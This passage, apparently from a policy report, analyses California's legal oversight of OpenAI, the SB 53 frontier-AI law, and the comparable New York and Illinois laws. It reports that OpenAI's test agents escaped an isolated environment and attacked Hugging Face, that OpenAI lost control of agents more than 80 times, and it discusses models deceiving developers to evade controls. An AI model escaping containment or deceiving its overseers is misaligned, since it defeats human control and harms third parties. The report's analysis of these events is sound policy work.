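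Bonta may have wanted the promise about location because of a September 2025 report in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as opposition to the restructuring grew. OpenAI denied having any plans to leave. After the deal, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had told Bonta the company wouldn't threaten to leave if the state sued it.

### The agreement a year later

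By the spring of 2026, the groups that had opposed the restructuring were asking Bonta to look at it again. In May, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wrote to him that OpenAI's directors had not followed California's legal procedures for approving a self-dealing transaction, one in which a charity's director has a financial interest. ArcaMax, reporting on the letter, noted that a jury had thrown out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman the week before.

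The Economic Security Project, a member of the coalition, used the record of that trial to argue that OpenAI may not have fully accounted for the nonprofit's assets. It also said that text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives raised questions about whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board. It saw growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta during his review.

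These are opponents' allegations, and no court has accepted them. But Bonta made his promise not to object conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, and he reserved all his rights. If the company did withhold something material, he has grounds to reopen the question.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The safety terms include the power to halt a release, but that couldn't prevent the break-in because the company was still testing the models. The safety committee's remit also covers development, so it could have asked for stricter testing beforehand, but the memorandum left that to its judgment.

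The regular meetings probably helped Bonta at first. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start," according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. He still had to open a formal investigation in September and serve a subpoena at the end of that month.

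### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued on November 16, 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the public benefit corporation. He couldn't rely on SB 53's incident-reporting rules, which according to KQED exclude the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, so he used two much older and broader kinds of law.

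The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but removed safeguards from them and missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), he also accuses the company of failing to carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. A public prosecutor can win such a case by showing that statements were likely to deceive people, without proving that anyone lost money.

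This claim lets courts enforce a developer's voluntary promises. Developers might respond by promising less, but SB 53 limits how much they can cut back because it requires large developers to publish a safety plan.

The second claim, public nuisance, concerns interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer or network connected to the internet. In California's best-known modern precedent, an appeals court in 2017 held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it while knowing the danger. They settled in 2019 for $305 million. The paint was still on the walls when the court ruled, whereas Bonta has to show a continuing danger from tests that have ended, at a company that says it has since tightened its controls. This seems the harder of his two claims, although further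 incidents would help him.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the practices and to abate (remove) the nuisance. He also wants the company to pay civil penalties, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). For oversight, the order to abate could matter more than the money, because it might let a judge in San Francisco set conditions on how OpenAI isolates and monitors the models it tests. The 2025 memorandum doesn't allow Bonta to set such conditions himself.

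The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that the company obstructed the state's inquiries. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. That might be a fair complaint about Bonta's choice of target,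 but it is a weak legal defense.

During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

It's harder to show that pressure from California changed how OpenAI tests its models. On August 26, before Bonta opened his formal investigation, the company announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. It paused training of its most capable models on September 25, five days before he served the subpoena, and resumed on October 1.

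### What the penalties could come to

The Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. With two defendants, that is at most $5,000 per violation, so the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. Two figures from the complaint, as Headwaters Wire reports them, can illustrate this, though they are not forecasts.

- If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face counted as one violation, the maximum would be 700 × $5,000 = $3.5 million.
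- If each of the roughly 17,600 actions those agents took counted as one, the maximum would be 17,600 × $5,000 = $88 million.

For the deception part of the case, a court would probably instead count, for example, the people OpenAI misled or the misleading statements it distributed, which could produce a much larger total. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of surgical mesh. The trial judge had counted many thousands of misleading instructions and marketing materials and set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum. California won even though Johnson & Johnson has its headquarters in New Jersey.

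### What the headquarters adds to the case

The Unfair Competition Law doesn't mention headquarters, and any company that deceives Californians can face a suit under it. But it matters where the conduct took place. In *Norwest Mortgage v. Superior Court* (1999), a California appeals court held that people in other states could sue under the law over wrongdoing in California, but not when both the wrongdoing and their injuries occurred outside the state.

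If a developer in Austin had run the same tests there, Bonta could still have argued that it misled its Californian customers. He would have had a weaker claim over the tests themselves, because both the testing and its main victim, New York-based Hugging Face, would have been outside the state. With OpenAI, he can say that the people who planned and supervised the tests work in San Francisco.

California can also reach witnesses more easily, because its courts can order residents to testify at a trial in the state. A Florida court can't summon a former OpenAI engineer from San Francisco to a trial in Florida. Florida's lawyers would normally have to get a subpoena through a California court and question the engineer in California. Former staff may be important witnesses in these cases. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball relays a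 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact with outside groups examining the July incident.

Having frontier AI developers headquartered in the state gives California a modest legal advantage, which is most useful for regulating what they do inside their laboratories before releasing a product. No court has yet ruled on how strong this advantage is in a case about AI testing.

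### Which cities can sue

Officials other than Bonta can also bring these claims in the name of the people of California. The Unfair Competition Law gives the same power to district attorneys and to the city attorneys of cities with more than 750,000 residents (Los Angeles, San Diego and San Jose). San Francisco's city attorney has it too, because San Francisco is both a city and a county. In a smaller city, a full-time city prosecutor can sue with the district attorney's consent. None of these officials needs Bonta's permission. More cities can bring public nuisance claims, since the city attorney of any city where a nuisance exists can sue to abate it.

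A district attorney can also seek penalties for violations both inside and outside the county, as the California Supreme Court held in *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020). San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, has used the law against distant companies. In 2024 he sued the operators, some based abroad, of websites that make fake nude images of real people. In December 2025 he brought unfair-competition and nuisance claims against ten large food companies over ultra-processed food.

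The power to sue under the Unfair Competition Law is probably the strongest that any city has over how a frontier developer behaves, as opposed to where it builds. It comes from a state statute, so the legislature could take it away. It doesn't depend on the developer being based in the city, so the city attorneys of San Diego and Los Angeles can use it as freely as Chiu can. Chiu may be a less likely plaintiff than they are, because San Francisco depends on AI companies for tax revenue and office rents.

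### States without a headquarters

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, five months before California did. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office acknowledged that the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group are both Delaware corporations with their principal place of business in San Francisco. That didn't stop it from suing, because its claims concern ChatGPT's effects on Floridians. The state accuses OpenAI and Altman of putting speed and profit ahead of safety while assuring users that the product was safe. Its suit includes a public nuisance claim and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation (OpenClassActions, *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*), four times California's maximum.

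Other states were also quicker than California to take formal action on the Hugging Face incident. On August 3, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, as the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The coalition also told Altman to preserve all records related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena, which its Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

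| Date | State action on OpenAI | Connection the state relied on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | California and Delaware set terms for the restructuring | Charity's business and assets (California); incorporation (Delaware) |
| June 2026 | Florida sues over ChatGPT | Product used by residents |
| August 2026 | 15 states demand records; Alabama issues a subpoena | Risk to residents |
| September 2026 | California opens a formal investigation and serves a subpoena | Conduct in the state; risk to residents |
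| October 2026 | Eight states sue over ChatGPT and escaped agents | Product used by residents; statements made to them |
| November 2026 | California sues over testing | Conduct in the state; statements made to residents |

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Seven of them have a Republican as attorney general (West Virginia, Nebraska, Montana, Kansas, Iowa, Idaho and Arkansas), and the eighth is Arizona, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Most of their argument is about harm to teenagers and other users. They also object to agents that hacked other companies, and they say OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

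These states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. That would restrict research more directly than anything Bonta is known to have asked for. An Arkansas judge who granted it would be setting a condition on research in San Francisco. Kevin Frazier objects when a state legislature does that, and a court order would raise the same problem. The demand also has little to do with the deception that these states have to prove. A judge may well be reluctant to grant it, but the states were able to request it even though OpenAI isn't headquartered in any of them.

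The record against Meta, another Californian company, suggests that such cases can succeed. New Mexico, with about two million people, won $942 million in penalties and other relief from Meta for misleading the public about children's safety. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $18 billion with nearly every state and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Those protections changed the product but didn't govern how Meta trains AI models. A case about harm to users is also easier to connect to New Mexico than one about a test that no customer saw.

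A group of 42 states led by New York is investigating OpenAI over safety and privacy. The states can share evidence and legal costs, and the investigation can continue if any one of them withdraws. If California's officials ever became too dependent on AI companies to challenge them, these states could proceed without California, although they would still need its courts to compel testimony from reluctant witnesses there.

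### The threat to leave

A developer that dislikes Californian law can threaten to move. So far, founders seem to move fairly readily, companies sometimes move their official addresses, and frontier laboratories mostly stay where their researchers are. SpaceX's AI business, for instance, is still in Palo Alto. OpenAI signed its 2025 promise after reports that it might leave, and its published reply to Bonta's lawsuit contained no threat to leave.

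Taxes have led some wealthy people to move. In late 2025, a health-care workers' union proposed a 2026 ballot measure that would impose a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of Californian billionaires. It would apply to anyone who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, so anyone who wanted to be sure of avoiding it had to leave before the vote. Several acted before the deadline. Business entities linked to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, left California around the end of the year, and the investor Peter Thiel's firm opened an office in Miami. Google stayed in Mountain View. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he was fine with paying the tax.

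In 2026, Washington State, where Microsoft is based, enacted a tax on incomes above $1 million. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had already moved from Seattle to Miami in 2023, but Amazon kept its headquarters in Seattle. These cases give states reason to worry about tax revenue from very rich residents. They are weak evidence that a safety rule would drive out a laboratory, because a laboratory, unlike a founder, would have to bring its researchers along.

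A company would also gain less by leaving than its executives might suggest. California taxes most companies that operate in several states according to the share of their sales made in California, so moving the head office to Austin would do little to reduce the corporate tax bill. The company would still fall within SB 53's definitions, and the Unfair Competition Law would still cover what it told its Californian customers. But California would lose general jurisdiction over the company, easier access to witnesses, and some of its claim over tests run outside the state.

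Tesla remained subject to California regulators after it moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021. The following year, California's motor-vehicle department accused it of misleading buyers with the name "Autopilot" for its driver-assistance software. A judge agreed in December 2025, and Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing early in 2026 to avoid a suspension of its license to sell cars there. But California doesn't license AI developers, so its officials would have to rely mainly on fines and lawsuits against one that had moved to Texas.

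## Do state safety laws change what developers do?

California can fine developers that violate SB 53, its law on the most serious dangers of frontier models, which took effect on January 1, 2026. In its first eleven months, the law seems to have changed what developers publish and what they send to the state, but there is little sign that it has changed how they train or test models. Some of the evidence that could show otherwise is confidential.

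### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have regulated developers' conduct more directly than SB 53 does. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, guard the model against theft, and make sure it could shut the model down completely (the "kill switch"). It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. For a first serious violation, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If the computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum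 for one violation of SB 53.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

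Newsom then asked a group of AI researchers and policy experts what the state should do instead. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, their June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener based SB 53 on it. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of the bill, lists three advocacy groups as sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

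SB 53 did not require a kill switch, create a state board, or ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models. It also left out liability for catastrophic harm, which Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* calls the most controversial part of SB 1047. A summer draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener dropped that requirement in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

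OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 too. In an August 2025 letter, it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or were working with the federal testing office, CAISI. The industry group Chamber of Progress asked for a veto, arguing that California's rules might not match those elsewhere, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI要監控訓練AI，法案補什麼* (林, 2026). Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

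Parts of SB 1047 have since returned. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on auditing. One sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and the other bars unregistered people from carrying out certain audits starting in 2029. As Xinhua describes them, the laws regulate auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire one. OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned of more fragmentation. Later that month, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

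### What the law requires

SB 53 applies in full only to large frontier developers, those above both its computing threshold (10^26 operations) and its revenue threshold ($500 million a year). Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties and aren't subject to the law's fines.

| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline | Practice before 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Most had a framework, but no AI law held them to it |
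| Publish a transparency report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones must add risk assessments | Before or at release | Common, but sometimes late |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No state duty |
| Summarize risks from internal use for the state | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | No state duty |
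| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times | General consumer law only |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

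In its framework, a developer must explain how it decides whether a model is capable enough to pose such a risk, and what it will do if so. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased models, internal governance, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. But the law mostly requires developers to describe their own approach. It doesn't set a capability level at which training must stop, so each developer decides how much risk to accept.

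The law requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it doesn't directly require the developer to have any, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out. Brookings overstates the law a little when it says frameworks must "include independent assessments." The 2026 paper warns that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check its reports. It also argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later.

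Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. An incident report can be short. The statutory text on CounselStack requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was being used internally.

A large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million each time it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement, or doesn't follow its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law also protects whistleblowers and stops cities from making their own rules on the same risks.

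### The incidents it leaves out

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only category that clearly covers a near miss is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it.

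OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in could plausibly fit only the category for deception. A lawyer might argue that the exclusion for tests doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. But the state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe. The state would face the same difficulty with the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI later admitted to the attorney general.

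The 15-day reporting deadline is another weakness, because it starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that monitors its models badly may discover it late or never. The California Attorney General's complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

In August, OpenAI asked California to address part of this problem by changing the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, as saying such rules could become a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI had used much the same argument against state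 rules a year earlier. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary. For now, though, the law's revenue threshold exempts smaller competitors from most of its duties.

### Which models count

Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so any list of covered models has to rely on estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. That is five times the threshold, so at least one model probably qualified before the law took effect.

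Reaching the threshold is much easier now. About 100,000 chips of the type common in 2024 could reach it in about a month, and xAI's parent company has enough power capacity for roughly 700,000, assuming each chip needs two kilowatts, including cooling and networking.

The flagship models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI almost certainly meet SB 53's threshold for training compute, but their smaller models may not. Newer models don't always take more computing power to train. Epoch AI's researchers argued in 2025 that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, though they expected GPT-6 to take more. SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish transparency reports for models below the threshold, even if it has trained another model that meets it.

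### What developers published before and after

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that large developers were already doing much of what the bill requires. It found that they had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and examples, reproduces the passage.

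In its framework from before the law, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, its capability results and its reasons for releasing a model, as excerpts in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) show. Large developers must now put similar information in a transparency report. Anthropic also routinely published long reports with its main models.

SB 53 requires developers to publish safety reports no later than they release the model, which was a bigger change for companies that had published late. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4.

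The best evidence on frameworks comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and tracked individual commitments from one version to the next. Zhu counted a change as material if, for example, it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, or how strongly it bound the company. The table gives Zhu's counts for large developers' revisions around and after the law's start date.

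| Developer | Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Developer's account of the changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | None |
| xAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | None |
| Anthropic | Version 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | Prose |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | Itemized |
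| Meta | Version 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | Itemized |
| Microsoft | Version 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | Itemized |

The table omits OpenAI because Zhu found no labeled version of its framework newer than the second, published in April 2025. It also omits Anthropic's smaller revisions.

These figures are mixed. xAI's last revision before the law took effect mostly strengthened its framework or added to it, as one would expect of a company preparing to comply. Its next revision, six months later, weakened far more commitments than it strengthened. Meta added 57 commitments, but Zhu didn't test whether they matched the subjects that SB 53 requires. Across the five 2026 revisions in the table, developers added 112 commitments and weakened, removed or moved 106.

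The law doesn't seem to have made changes easier to notice. Zhu checked whether a reader could identify each material change from the developer's explanation. Readers would have missed, or seen only in vague terms, 60% of the changes in revisions before 2026 and 67% of those since. (These figures exclude xAI, which gave no explanations.) Across both periods, developers left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

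Zhu attributes part of this to how lawmakers wrote the rule. SB 53 requires developers to justify material modifications but not to list each change. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment.

There are good reasons for caution about these numbers. Only eight revisions came with an explanation that Zhu could measure, and one of those was by Naver, a South Korean company. Apart from Zhu, all the coders were language models. They often disagreed about whether an explanation fully announced a change or only hinted at it, although the main results held up when Zhu used different models. Zhu does not claim that the law caused any of the changes.

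xAI's June 2026 revision deserves the attorney general's attention. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no explanation of any kind. Unless xAI published its reasons somewhere that Zhu missed, this is hard to reconcile with the duty to publish a justification within 30 days. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, though, and the statute doesn't define a "material modification."

Since December 2025, Anthropic has had both its older Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu found that some of the policy's commitments on security audits had moved into the compliance framework. If only the compliance framework counts as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the state can probably punish Anthropic for violating it but not for violating the older policy. Anthropic has also removed three earlier versions of the compliance framework from its website, so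 outsiders can't check its published list of changes against the old texts.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The best-known accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The group reasoned as follows:

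1. OpenAI classified the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability, the first time it had done so.
2. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment in such models, meaning protections in case the model deceived its developers or worked against them.
3. OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.
4. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so the release broke the law.

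OpenAI disputed the second step. It said the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal independently over a long period. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the model hadn't shown such autonomy in testing and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on indirect measures and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that these methods couldn't rule the ability out.

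Before 2026, this dispute would have been about whether OpenAI had kept a voluntary promise. Now it is also about whether the company broke the law, though that remains unsettled. The dispute also shows how a developer can reduce its legal risk with vague wording. An outsider can check whether a developer followed a framework that requires safeguards above a certain test score, but a violation is much harder to prove if the safeguards apply when experts judge a model to be sufficiently autonomous.

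Developers were already removing specific figures from their frameworks before anyone could fine them for breaking them. Google DeepMind once tied a threshold to a model that could double the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. Zhu found that a later version dropped both the number and the dates, while the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened." SB 53 may give developers another reason to remove such details, but weakening hasn't become more common since the law took effect. Of the commitments that developers strengthened or weakened, they weakened 78% before 2026 and 72% since.

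### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, California doesn't appear to have brought any case under SB 53. In late 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). If his office has investigated the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, it hasn't announced a result.

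Bonta's November suit against OpenAI doesn't appear to include an SB 53 claim. The first page of his complaint cites only the older laws on unfair competition and nuisance, and Johnson mentions none. Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes.

It's a little surprising that SB 53 isn't more prominent in the complaint, which says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies." That resembles one of the violations SB 53 punishes. Bonta may have preferred the Unfair Competition Law because it doesn't limit him to arguing over what a framework required. That law also lets a judge order changes to how the company works, while SB 53's penalty section provides only fines.

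Nobody outside the government can say how many incidents developers have reported. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish an anonymized summary until 2027. A total of zero could mean that there were no serious incidents, that developers failed to notice or report them, or that the definition of an incident is too narrow.

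### A minimum or a copy of existing practice

Supporters of SB 53 say it turns voluntary promises into a minimum that companies can't abandon under pressure from competitors. 林 reports that Anthropic made this argument when it published its compliance framework. Newsom similarly describes the law as setting "baseline requirements" for safe AI in the recitals of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

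Critics think SB 53 mostly requires what companies had already chosen to do. The legislature's own finding supports them, and so does the omission of SB 1047's strictest parts. Anthropic's experience is also a problem for the first view. It had argued that companies needed a legal minimum to stop them from backing away from their promises, but SB 53 didn't prevent it from weakening, removing or moving 56 commitments in its own policy in 2026.

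The critics are mostly right about the content of the frameworks, but under SB 53 a large developer now risks a penalty if it has no framework, ignores the one it has, or publishes its safety report weeks after a release. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are also new. But a developer can replace its framework with a weaker one if it explains why, and SB 53 gives the state no power to reject the new version. These requirements could matter more later, if competition makes some companies want to stop publishing altogether.

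It's harder to find a change in model testing that is clearly due to SB 53. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. This is how a safety framework is supposed to work, and SB 53 gave OpenAI a legal reason to follow its own. But OpenAI had also just had a very public security failure, so it might well have paused without the law.

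European law makes it harder still to isolate California's influence. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice must maintain a similar framework, explain how each update changed it, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Most of the large American developers signed, so they could have revised their frameworks in 2026 as much because of the EU as because of California. Meta declined to sign in 2025, which makes its 57 new commitments somewhat better evidence of California's influence, although it must still comply with the EU's AI Act.

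Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Researchers could compare the release date of every frontier model since 2023 with the date of its safety report, to see whether late reports became rarer in 2026. They could also compare how frameworks changed at companies that SB 53 covers and at companies it doesn't. Naver might serve as a comparison, but one company isn't enough.

The most useful evidence is companies' internal information on how long they tested each model, which safeguards they added, and whether they delayed any release because the framework required it. Some of this may be in the summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. Incident reports, at least, can reach lawmakers before they decide whether to amend SB 53, since state officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

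## Do the states' frontier laws conflict with each other?

New York and Illinois have also passed laws for frontier developers, and both take effect on January 1, 2027, a year after California's SB 53 did. Lawyers who advise these developers disagree about the laws' combined effect. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) told clients of the law firm Skadden in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was adding to an "emerging patchwork." Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), published the same month, concluded that the three states had created "a de facto national compliance standard." The three laws are similar enough to compare duty by duty and see whether a developer can obey all of them at once.

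### The three laws side by side

The table compares California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, with New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
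| Models covered | Training took more than 10^26 operations | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California |
| "Large" developer | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Same |
| What developers publish | Safety framework (large developers); transparency report on each new model | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same as California, with risk summaries in machine-readable form, plus audit results |
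| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Ownership statement filed with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
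| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

The three laws define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in almost the same words, but they differ significantly on ownership statements. In New York and Illinois, a large developer can't build, release or run a frontier model in the state without a current statement. If the company is private, the statement must name anyone who owns 5% or more of it. Large developers there must also share the cost of administering the law. The requirement is closer to registration than to a license, because neither law expressly lets officials refuse a complete statement, and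 the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

Illinois, like California, stops its cities from making their own rules for frontier models. New York's law is silent on the subject.

### Why New York's law now resembles California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53, and early versions of the act were stricter than either state's final law. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), New York lawmakers removed a duty to hire outside evaluators, a ban on releasing high-risk models, and rules for cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs.

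Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. A few months later, lawmakers repealed its main article and replaced it with one that closely follows California's law, including the legislature's findings. Oversight moved from the attorney general to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes this move to aligning with California.

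CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect." Once California had settled on a text the industry could accept, lawmakers elsewhere could copy that compromise. The same few companies also lobbied in each state, and lawmakers coordinated with one another.

New York narrowed its incident-reporting requirement to match California's. The earlier text required developers to report more kinds of incidents, including, according to National Law Review, the escape of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and critical failures of technical controls. It was also due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, around March 2026. Under that text, OpenAI might have had to report July's break-in at Hugging Face to New York within 72 hours. The amended law wasn't yet in force in July, and its narrower definition would probably have excluded the break-in anyway, as California's does.

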